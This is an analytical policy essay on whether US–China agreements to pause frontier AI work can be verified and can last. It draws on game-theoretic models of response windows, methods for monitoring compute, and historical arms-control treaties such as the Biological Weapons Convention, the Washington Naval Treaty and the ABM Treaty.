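Inspectors only have to catch a cheater early enough for the other country to respond. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates how much time that gives them. Gan considers a leader and a follower that both pause work on stronger models but continue safety research, as the United States and China do for five years in the AI Futures Project's Plan A.

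The calculation starts with catch-up time, the time the follower would need to reach a leader that had stopped. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of methods the leader has already found. Once the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research when the leader stops, the follower needs (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u* times its original lag to catch up. This factor is 1 with no diffusion and 2 when diffusion is about four times as large as the follower's own research. In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up, a factor of 2. Both durations come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, and Gan fits the strength of diffusion to them.

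The response window is the catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own work. It shrinks during the pause, even if both countries comply and the gap between their models stays the same, because companies keep installing chips to serve customers. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles the pace of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A secret program that starts in the second year therefore closes the same gap faster than one that starts in the first.

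In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race, while a country that breaks out unanswered gets 3.2. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and the cheater gets 1.0. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent. If findings arrive at random, the monthly rate needed to deter cheating is ln(2.2/1.5), or 0.383, divided by the response window in months. Here 2.2 is a successful cheater's gain over racing, and 1.5 is each country's gain over racing when both pause.

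That 1.5 is also the most a country will pay for monitoring. Gan sets the cost of monitoring at 27 for a rate of one finding a month, so neither country will pay for more than 1.5/27 findings a month, or about 5.6 per 100 months.

| Month in which cheating starts | Months needed to catch up | Findings needed per 100 months |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0 | 12.0 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 3.7 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 4.4 |
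| 18 | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 6.7 |

At month 18.9, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months, so the required rate rises above 5.6. An agreement can hold until then. After that, the two countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring would cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can last until month 31.8. By then, the time left in the planned 36-month pause is shorter than a cheater would need to catch up, and the model no longer applies. If monitoring costs twice as much, an agreement cannot start at all. Cooperation would end earlier, at month 10.9, with either a two-month delay in restarting work or compute that doubled every three months. If both countries committed to the same safety research and inspectors could verify the commitment, the pause would be more valuable, which would extend cooperation to month 25.5.

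A follower with more compute would catch up faster. One that was six months behind but had as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, which rules out an agreement at the standard monitoring cost. This is another objection to offering China chips in exchange for restraint, because the chips would shorten the time Washington had to respond to a breach.

The dates depend on payoffs and monitoring costs that Gan chose for illustration. A nervous government might also want more than deterrence, because at the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about 68 percent of the time. By Gan's formula, cutting that to 10 percent from the start would take about 19 findings per 100 months, more than three times what the two countries would pay for.

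Gan also assumes that a leader that is overtaken has lost, but in the same calibration, a leader that kept waiting for the full three years would still be the first to reach AI better than the top human experts, in month 39.6. A breach is therefore decisive only if the cheater can do lasting damage with a temporary lead. The threat to restart must also be believable. In one version, Gan uses the AI Futures Project's more frightening scenario, in which a full-speed race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A government that caught its rival cheating would rather keep waiting than join such a race, so the threat would not deter cheating. Safety research gradually makes a race less dangerous, and cooperation can hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

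### If one side values the deal less

Gan mostly gives the two countries equal stakes. In one variation, the leader would win 55 percent of strategic control in a race instead of 50. The follower then gains less from pausing and more from breaking out, and the last date for cooperation moves up from month 18.9 to month 10.8. This follower expects to lose the race, whereas a skeptical state doubts that the race will decide much.

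Gan's formulas imply an effect of skepticism that Gan does not calculate. Suppose a skeptical China gains half as much as the United States from the pause, 0.75 instead of 1.5, and would also gain half as much from cheating. Inspectors would still need a 32 percent chance of catching China cheating, because both gains shrink by the same proportion. But China would pay for only half as much monitoring. Since Gan has both countries pay for the same level of monitoring, this has the same effect as doubling its cost, and the agreement cannot start.

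The United States could save the pause by paying part of China's share of the monitoring cost, which would mean paying China to accept inspection as well as to hold back. Together the two countries would gain 2.25 from the pause, and the monitoring needed at the start would cost them 1.72. Their combined gain would cover the rising cost until about month 10.

That calculation halves China's costs along with its stakes, but the costs would probably fall by less. In Gan's example, a country that restarts after catching a cheater recovers strategic value worth 1.2, at a cost of 0.8 in extra development and risk. If China valued control at less than two-thirds of what Gan assumes and the costs stayed the same, it would not restart. The United States could then cheat without provoking a race, however good the inspections were. Beijing might restart anyway, because stronger models also earn money,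 which Gan's payoffs leave out. Otherwise, to deter cheating, it would need a threat it could easily carry out, such as cutting off rare earths.

### What inspectors could check in 2026

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, distinguish three tasks: watching known data centers, keeping new chips from disappearing, and finding chips that are already hidden. They expect the first two to remain feasible even if dangerous work comes to need fewer chips, but they expect finding hidden chips to become steadily harder.

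Inspectors at a declared site could combine cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and repeat runs of work the owner has reported. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) describes a test that looks for signs of training in a facility's electricity use. In one set of trials, the test flagged 68 percent of the training runs within an hour and all of them within six hours. Some other workloads resemble training closely enough to set it off. Even so, a few hours is very short compared with a response window of several months.

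New chips are fairly easy to follow because few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that frontier chips need, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors could track each chip from the factory to a monitored building, although China would have to open its own chip plants too. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes using export enforcement, including remote video inspections of data centers, to test methods that an international agreement could later adopt. The tracking in the Chip Security Act would be a start, but American checks on smuggling would not let Beijing inspect the United States.

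Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips. Epoch traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. Hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites can reliably find data centers that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, but may miss smaller ones. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40 percent of its peak speed could repeat DeepSeek's V3 training run in about nine days. V3 is far from the frontier now, but its training run was three times the limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

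A state could also hide a larger site's power supply. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts and notes that some naval reactors produce power in the low hundreds of megawatts. It gives its top feasibility rating to human sources, including spies and whistleblowers.

Safeguards built into the chips would reduce the need for visiting inspectors. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose adding a small processor to each AI chip that could prove what the chip had done or refuse work that broke the rules. They argue that existing commercial security designs probably aren't strong enough, because chip companies hurry products to market and do not plan for attacks by governments. Each country would also fear that the other had hidden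 a weakness in the design. One solution is to fit each chip with two processors, one from each side, and lock the chip whenever their outputs differ.

Inspectors would have to watch the factories as well. Aarne and Petrie suggest taking apart a random sample of finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would have a 63 percent chance of including at least one from a batch of 1,000 compromised devices. None of this is ready for a treaty. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes the mechanisms that treaty verification most needs as still in research and development. These include metering compute on the chip and proving how a model was trained.

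A limit on automated AI research would be harder to check than a limit on training. Scher reports that researchers developed about half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with less computing power than eight H100s provide, and he considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. Some methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a cheater would eventually need more chips to test them. Scher lists 28 ways to verify research limits, but some are not ready for use, and several, including whistleblower rewards and interviews, depend on people. AI systems that do the research would be easier to hide than human researchers, though inspecting them raises fewer legal objections.

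### When inspections reveal too much

An agreement can fail even if every inspection method works. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that monitoring must reveal enough to assure the other side of compliance, but not so much that the other side could use the information to attack or outcompete the inspected country. Their model implies that states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying. In practice, an inspection that confirms a base has no banned weapons may also reveal how to attack it.

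Coe and Vaynman use Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War as an example. Iraq had suspended its weapons of mass destruction programs by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government believed the United States would use them to help overthrow it. The United States took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. During the Cold War, most arms agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each could count without the other's help. They accepted inspections only where they thought inspectors would learn little beyond whether the other side was complying, as with the intermediate-range missiles they banned in 1987.

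The trade-off is most severe when the restricted activity is small, quick and similar to civilian work, as AI research is, and when the country is generally secretive, as China is. Inspectors in a Chinese data center might see customers' data, unpublished models, the performance of Huawei's chips, or Nvidia chips bought despite US export controls. American companies would worry as much about their trade secrets, but a free press and frequent leaks already expose a good deal about these companies.

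A skeptical state sees less reason to take these risks. Signing exposes its secrets immediately, while protection against a rival's AGI matters only if AGI proves decisive. China may need little watching because it has little wish to cheat, but Washington cannot observe this and would ask for intrusive inspections anyway. Gan counts only the money spent on monitoring, not the secrets it exposes. If a country thought the exposure was as bad as the expense of inspections, its total burden would double, and in the example no agreement could begin.

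Automatic measurement may help, since a power meter or a security processor reveals much less than a human inspector. Politics may matter too. In a 2026 book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty caused by domestic change, such as a new leader, can make rivals that had expected to be deceived more willing to take a calculated risk on arms control agreements with intensive inspections.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

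The United States has itself supported a ban despite doubts about inspections. President Nixon ended the American offensive biological weapons program in November 1969, and the United States wanted other countries to be bound as well. In a 1971 *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, Henry Kissinger told Nixon that inspections could not be effective without being extraordinarily intrusive, "to us as well as to the USSR". He wrote that all the agencies thought complaint procedures were adequate because biological weapons also had "questionable utility".

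In a *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush)*, Kenneth Rush reasoned the same way about chemical weapons. He thought the strictness of verification should depend on how useful the weapons were and how much a violation could endanger American security. He called the measures in the biological convention "minimal".

Washington, London and Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. In 1973 and 1974 the Soviet leadership created Biopreparat, an organization that hid work on biological weapons behind civilian biotechnology. According to *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999), it had 52 sites and probably at least 50,000 employees at its height, and civilian work never made up much more than 15 percent of the activity at any site. The Defense Ministry's own facilities probably employed another 15,000 people. *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other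 Asilomar Enigmas* adds that a Soviet program to make weapons with recombinant DNA was under way before the convention took effect in 1975.

The two governments had judged the weapons differently. *The History of Anthrax Weaponization in the Soviet Union* concludes that Moscow considered its program very important. Washington, like other Western governments, decided that the weapons mattered little. Davis thinks the American judgment was partly mistaken, since the United States had produced usable weapons before it stopped. Because of their judgment, Western governments also stopped looking for the weapons. They closed intelligence desks, moved or retired specialists, and cut budgets. Even after anthrax escaped from a facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979, a senior British official called the biological threat "nebulous".

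Without inspections, the Soviet Union also could not see that the Americans had stopped. Davis reports that the Soviet Union did not believe the United States would be foolish enough to abandon such weapons and regarded the convention as worthless. If China held back because it doubted AGI, Washington might not believe it either. Inspections would then protect China as well, by letting it prove that it had stopped.

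American compliance was also incomplete. In 1975 a Senate committee learned that CIA officers had kept about 11 grams of shellfish toxin after Nixon ordered it destroyed. The amount was tiny compared with the Soviet program, but the case shows that an agency can keep something its government has decided it does not need.

The West learned the extent of Biopreparat from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected in 1989, and a British and American team first visited Biopreparat sites in January 1991. Kanadjan Alibekov, a former senior deputy director, defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the program had existed since the convention began, according to *A Historical Review of Military Medical Strategies for Fighting Infectious Diseases*.

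One major finding in about 15 years is roughly a sixth of the rate that Gan's example requires at the start of a pause. The comparison is crude, because the convention had no inspectors and Western governments were hardly looking. The Soviet Union also never used the weapons, so the delay harmed the United States much less than missing a decisive AGI program would. But a secret AI project would have fewer insiders who could expose it. Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide have the skills to advance frontier AI, which is probably fewer than Biopreparat and the Soviet Defense Ministry's facilities employed together.

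## Whether limits last once a party changes its mind

A government that regrets an agreement can leave openly, or threaten to leave unless it gets better terms, instead of breaking it in secret. Suppose China signs the one-sided deal in the worked example when it gives decisive AGI a 10 percent chance. It receives 18.9 points and expects to lose 5.4 from the limits. If it comes to share the American estimate of 60 percent a few years later, it will expect to lose 32.4 points from the same limits, and its leaders would no longer sign the deal.

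### The commitment problem

Nobody can force a great power to keep a promise that it later wants to break. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The other party knows the promise may be broken, so it offers less at the start or refuses to make a deal, even when both would gain from a promise that held.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, divides cooperation into two stages. States first hold out for the terms they prefer, and once they agree, each must resist the temptation to break the deal. New circumstances or a shift in power can reopen the bargaining. In his model, a state keeps its word as long as

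*r* × *D* ≤ ln[(*a* + *c*) / (*a* − *z*)]

Here *z* is the state's yearly benefit from the deal, *a* is its yearly gain from breaking the deal before the other side responds, and *c* is its yearly loss once cooperation has collapsed. *D* is the number of years the other side takes to notice and respond, and *r* is the state's discount rate.

Suppose a deal is worth 0.5 a year to each side, with *c* at 1 and the discount rate *r* at 10 percent. If breaking the deal brings 1.5 a year, a state keeps the deal even when its rival would need nine years to respond. If the state's view of AGI changes so much that breaking the deal seems worth 20 a year, it keeps the deal only if the rival can respond within nine months. A government that expects AGI to settle the rivalry soon will also care less about punishment in later years. With the same gain of 20 a year and a discount rate of 50 percent, the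 rival would have to respond in less than two months. Inspections that were fast enough when a state was skeptical of AGI may therefore be far too slow once it changes its mind.

Fearon also finds that lopsided agreements are harder to enforce, because the state with the worse terms has more reason to leave. If a state's share in the example is 0.2 instead of 0.5, the nine years fall to about six and a half.

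Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studies rivals whose relative power is changing. To keep a state that is strong for now from fighting for a good share of whatever is in dispute, its weaker rival must promise it a share of future benefits. But a rival that is growing stronger quickly "is certain to want to renege" later, so the strong state foresees this and attacks while it still can. Powell shows that bargaining fails when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each state takes what it could secure by fighting. In his simplest case, if governments are patient and a war would destroy a fifth of the benefits, a shift of more than 25 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause war.

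Powell's model is about changes in power, whereas in the example only China's beliefs change. But those new beliefs could lead China to recognize a change in power that it had missed. While skeptical, China thinks it has traded away a freedom of little use. Once convinced, it sees that it has agreed to let the United States become overwhelmingly strong, and it has no reason to trust American promises about what happens afterward. It might then leave the agreement, and it would also have a motive to sabotage American projects while it could. Caring about the long term does not necessarily help. Tingley finds that when one side expects to gain bargaining strength, a greater chance of continued interaction makes war more likely.

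In Powell's wars, both states would prefer some settlement to fighting if they could be sure it would last. Here, once both governments put the chance of decisive AGI at 60 percent, the one-sided deal no longer offers a joint gain, so even a perfectly binding promise would only hold China to a bad bargain.

At a payment of 18.9, China regrets the deal once it puts the chance that AGI will be decisive above 35 percent. Starting from 10 percent, it would get there after news about five times as likely if AGI will be decisive as if it won't. China would therefore tend to abandon the limits if AGI will be decisive, which is the only case where they matter. The US would mostly be paying for delay, which could still be valuable because a country that starts again late may not catch up.

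A mutual freeze is less vulnerable to this problem. In the example, with *q* at 0.1, withdrawing openly would restart a race that China expects to lose. The race is worth −5.6 to China if it puts *p* at 10 percent and −33.6 if it puts *p* at 60 percent. A higher estimate gives China more reason to cheat secretly on a freeze but less reason to withdraw from it. The United States is more likely to withdraw because it expects to win the race.

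### Balloons

Governments agreed to the first modern limit on air warfare when they had little idea what aircraft could do. The Russian government put the subject on the program of the 1899 peace conference at The Hague. Delegates first considered a permanent ban on dropping explosives from balloons, but an American delegate, Captain William Crozier, persuaded them to limit it to five years. He argued that balloons were then useless for bombing, but that later aircraft might be accurate enough to shorten wars.

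The ban bound its parties only in wars among themselves. According to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Declaration concerning the prohibition of the discharge of projectiles and explosives*, it took effect on 4 September 1900 and ended on 4 September 1905. Austria-Hungary, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia ratified it, but Britain did not sign.

In those five years the first Zeppelin airship and the Wright brothers' airplane flew. lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,1) prohibiting Projectiles from Balloons* attributes the great powers' more reserved attitude at the second conference, in 1907, to this progress. France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia did not join the renewed ban, and Austria-Hungary signed but never ratified it, so Britain and the United States were the only great powers to ratify.

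The renewed ban, printed in the UK Treaty Series' *International Declaration Prohibiting the Discharge of Projectiles and Explosives from Balloons* (1910), had no fixed end date and was to last until the close of a third peace conference. Any party could leave on a year's notice, and the ban would stop applying in any war that a non-party joined. The third conference never met, so the ban is still formally in force. Italy's bombing of Libya from airplanes in 1911 and the bombing of cities from the air in the First World War did not break it.

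The agreement lasted only five years, so no government had to break its word to abandon it. It expired just as aircraft were becoming worth having, which released France and Germany. Britain, by contrast, came to favor the limit, perhaps because aircraft threatened to make the English Channel a poorer defense. Because governments that changed their minds about aircraft could leave freely, the agreement gave the others almost no benefit.

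### Battleships

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was much more demanding. Its text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), limited battleships and battle cruisers to 525,000 tons each for Britain and the United States, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The parties also scrapped many existing ships. Japan accepted three-fifths of the American tonnage in return for a promise that Britain and the United States would build no new fortifications or naval bases on most of their Pacific islands.

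The negotiators of the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty expected technology to change. They treated all existing aircraft carriers as experimental, so a navy could replace one at any age within its total tonnage limit. The United States was to call a conference on technical developments after eight years, and any party whose security situation had changed could ask for one sooner. The treaty would run until the end of 1936 and then continue until two years after a party gave notice to end it.

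In 1930 the main parties agreed to build no replacement battleships until the end of 1936. But by then many Japanese officers saw the ratio as a humiliation, and after Japan seized Manchuria in 1931 it expected more trouble with the United States. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty on schedule. In *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Ambassador Hirosi Saito called keeping the treaty in force "inadmissible" and asked for an end to the ratios, but denied any intention of naval expansion. Papers Past's *Denounced by Japan* reports that naval authorities in Tokyo joyfully radioed the decision to their squadrons.

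Secretary of State Cordell Hull pointed out that the limits still had two years to run. In *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull* (1934), he offered to use that time for negotiation. He defended unequal fleets by arguing that countries have different defensive needs, so equal security does not require equal armaments. The Japanese delegation walked out of the next naval conference. In November 1937, less than a year after the treaty expired, Japan laid down the *Yamato*, a battleship almost twice the old size limit.

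Japan's ambitions had grown, and the ratio had become harder to defend at home. Every party already knew in 1922 that battleships were useful, so the case is better evidence for Fearon's point about lopsided deals than for the effect of a new belief about technology. The treaty still held for more than 13 years, and the notice period worked as intended, though the United States could not quickly make up for the Pacific bases it had left unfortified.

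### Missile defenses

The United States is the closest match to a skeptical state that later changed its mind. In 1972 many American officials doubted that missile defenses could work and feared that trying to build them would provoke the Soviet Union into building more missiles. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each country two sites with up to 100 interceptors each, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. The treaty also banned developing and testing defenses based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. It had no end date, but a country could leave on six months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardized its supreme interests and stated what those events were (University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems*, 1972). The United States thought it was giving up so little that it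 shut its only site in 1976.

The ABM Treaty survived the first serious change of mind, Reagan's enthusiasm for missile defense in 1983. His administration proposed a looser interpretation that would have allowed more testing, but Congress refused to fund tests that the traditional interpretation prohibited. Space-based defenses were also far from ready, so Reagan could continue his research without leaving the treaty. At Reykjavik he offered to stay in it for another ten years.

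By 2001 the United States had a ground-based interceptor that had hit targets in tests, North Korea had fired a long-range missile over Japan, and Russia was too weak to respond as the Soviet Union might have. On 13 December President George W. Bush gave notice that the United States would withdraw from the ABM Treaty, which he said hindered the government's ability to protect people from attacks by terrorists or rogue states (Bush 2001, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*). The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002, and two days later work began on interceptor silos in Alaska.

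Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security, an assurance the White House welcomed in its *Response to Russian Statement on U.S. ABM Treaty Withdrawal* (2001). But in 2018 he presented a set of new nuclear weapons as Russia's answer to the withdrawal. The six months' notice had given Moscow time to adjust its diplomacy, but not to develop weapons in response.

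### A limit that survived

The United States and the Soviet Union kept to the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbids nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, even when such tests became more useful. Opponents warned that the treaty would hold back missile defense, because designers needed to know how nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere would affect radars and warheads. Within a few years the United States wanted to build missile defenses, and in the 1980s American scientists worked on an X-ray laser that would be powered by a nuclear explosion in space.

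Part of the explanation is that each state could easily tell if the other had resumed atmospheric testing and could then do the same. Fearon calls the treaty "straightforwardly self-enforcing" for this reason. The United States also kept aircraft and test sites ready for years, so its threat to resume was believable. Both countries could keep testing underground, which met most of their needs. Atmospheric tests had also become very unpopular because fallout reached people everywhere.

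An AI agreement could copy some of this. If it left applied AI and safety research open, a state that changed its mind would still have legal ways to pursue part of what it wanted. But a country that resumed atmospheric testing gained no decisive advantage before its rival followed. With AGI, the rival might follow too late, which is the difficulty behind Gan's response window.

These four treaties are a small, hand-picked set, so they cannot show how often limits survive a change of mind. Treaties that ended publicly are easier to remember than ones that parties quietly kept. The list also leaves out agreements that states never signed because they foresaw the problem. Fearon warns of a related bias, since governments seldom bargain seriously over limits they expect to be unenforceable. In each case, other things changed along with the value of the weapon. Japan's politics shifted, for example,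 and the Soviet Union collapsed. None of these weapons threatened to escape its owner's control, so the cases are weak evidence of how a government would act if it became convinced of AGI's dangers as well as its power.

### What the clauses can do

A short term with renewal protects the state that changes its mind. If China had signed for two years, it would lose at most two years of development before it could decline to renew. The United States could stop paying, but would have no assurance of restraint beyond the current term. Short agreements are also easier to reach, because states have less reason to hold out for better terms when those terms won't bind them for long. In one of Fearon's examples, the better terms are worth 20 percent more than the worse ones and leaders discount the future by 10 percent a year. The expected delay before agreement is one year, and by his formula it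 doubles if leaders discount the future by only 5 percent a year. A two-year AI agreement might therefore be possible when a permanent one is not, though the parties would have to renegotiate every two years.

Scheduled reviews alone protect neither state. The parties to the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty met every five years, and at the first review, in 1977, they agreed that the treaty had worked well and needed no amendment, according to Fredsakademiet. Amendment required both governments' consent, so a state unhappy with the limits could complain but not change them on its own. Japan used the last of the naval powers' conferences to demand equality and then left. A review does force governments to say what has changed, and the other side may learn early that a partner is losing interest.

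Notice periods mainly protect the other state. Japan had to observe the limits for two more years after it gave notice. In the worked example, if the limits last ten years and their burden is spread evenly, a convinced China would expect to lose about 6.5 points by observing two years of notice. Washington could use the time to tighten chip controls or prepare its laboratories. The protection lasts only while the departing state complies, and a government that thinks AGI is months away may prefer to cheat. The departing state can also legally hire researchers and design its next models during the notice period, as the Japanese navy planned its battleships during Japan's. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds a year, a developer that resumed after two years would need only a ninth as much to reach the same level.

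Limits can also change automatically with measured capability. The 1930 and 1936 naval treaties had escalator clauses that let a party build more if an outsider's building threatened its security. Britain, France and the United States used one in 1938 to raise their battleship limit from 35,000 to 45,000 tons. A similar clause in an AI agreement could raise China's ceiling whenever the strongest American model passed a fixed test. That would protect China if it changed its mind, because it could never fall further behind than the agreed gap, but Washington would benefit less from the agreement.

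A limit that tightens as models approach a dangerous threshold, as in the conditional treaty proposed in 2025, is meant to protect the other state. But the results that trigger it might also convince the government that doubted AGI, so the limit protects the other state only if leaving the agreement is slow or has serious consequences. The two governments would also have to agree on the measurements, which is harder for a model's ability than for a ship's tonnage.

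Who benefits from spreading payments over time depends on the schedule. Take the same ten-year deal, with China leaving at the end of year four after its estimate rises from 10 to 60 percent. Assume that it recovers the chance of winning it would have lost in the last six years. By the American estimate, the outcomes are:

| When the United States pays 18.9 | China's result | American result |
|---|---:|---:|
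| All at signing | 5.9 | −5.9 |
| In ten equal yearly parts | −5.4 | 5.4 |
| All at the end of year ten | −13.0 | 13.0 |

Payment at signing protects the state that later changes its mind, so the payer is safer with yearly payments and safest with a single payment at the end. A single payment at the end also gives the skeptical state a growing reason to stay. If China changed its mind a few months into year five, it would stay because the payment still to come would be worth more than what it would lose by keeping the limits for the remaining time. But China would have to trust the United States to pay at the end. This is Powell's problem again, with the United States as the state growing stronger.

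Yearly payments also protect the United States if its own expectations fall. If Washington came to think decisive AGI was only 10 percent likely, the limits would be worth 0.54 a year to it, and it would stop making the yearly payment of 1.89.

### What an early deal could leave behind

An early deal might still be worthwhile if it built habits and institutions that made the next one easier. The best evidence for this is the Standing Consultative Commission, which the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty created. Its members handled ambiguous activities, agreed on procedures for dismantling equipment and considered amendments. The commission could not punish anyone, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) calls it a vital body through which Washington and Moscow stayed in contact even when other diplomacy broke down. According to Fredsakademiet's account of the early years,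 each time the United States raised a question, either the Soviet activity stopped or further information eased American concern.

The commission outlasted several crises and changes of government, but it could not keep the United States in the treaty once American leaders thought the limits were harmful. Thirteen years of naval cooperation did not keep Japan in the Washington treaty either. In both cases, the habit of cooperating probably made the exit more orderly. The departing government gave notice, explained its reasons, and kept its ships or interceptors within the limits until the last day or close to it.

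An orderly exit would be useful in AI because a sudden one could frighten a rival into sabotage. The institutions could also make a later mutual agreement easier to set up. Inspectors who had spent three years counting chips at declared data centers would know the buildings, the normal patterns of use and each other. If both governments then put the probability of decisive AGI at 60 percent, the mutual freeze in the worked example would have a joint gain of 24, and building an inspection system would use up less of it.

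Fearon argues, however, that governments bargain harder over an institution's rules if they expect it to last, because they will live with those rules for longer. Negotiators who present a modest first step as the foundation of a permanent system may therefore make that step harder to agree.

The terms of the early deal matter even more. If a one-sided agreement raised the United States' chance of winning from 70 to 85 percent, China would have to give it at least 25.8 points to bring it into a later freeze, compared with 9.6 before. Washington would prefer a freeze without compensation only if the chance of catastrophe were above about 26 percent, up from about 17. China would also remember the first deal as a trick. An early agreement with equal rules, even very light ones, would leave inspectors and working contacts in place without increasing the American lead or causing resentment.

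The incident channel that the two governments planned in September 2026 could be a small start. The consultative commission had permanent commissioners, a duty to consider doubtful cases and the authority to consider amendments. Neither government has publicly proposed anything like these for AI, though both could accept them now without limiting any model. If a commission already existed when Beijing or Washington changed its mind, the two governments could renegotiate there before one of them left the agreement.
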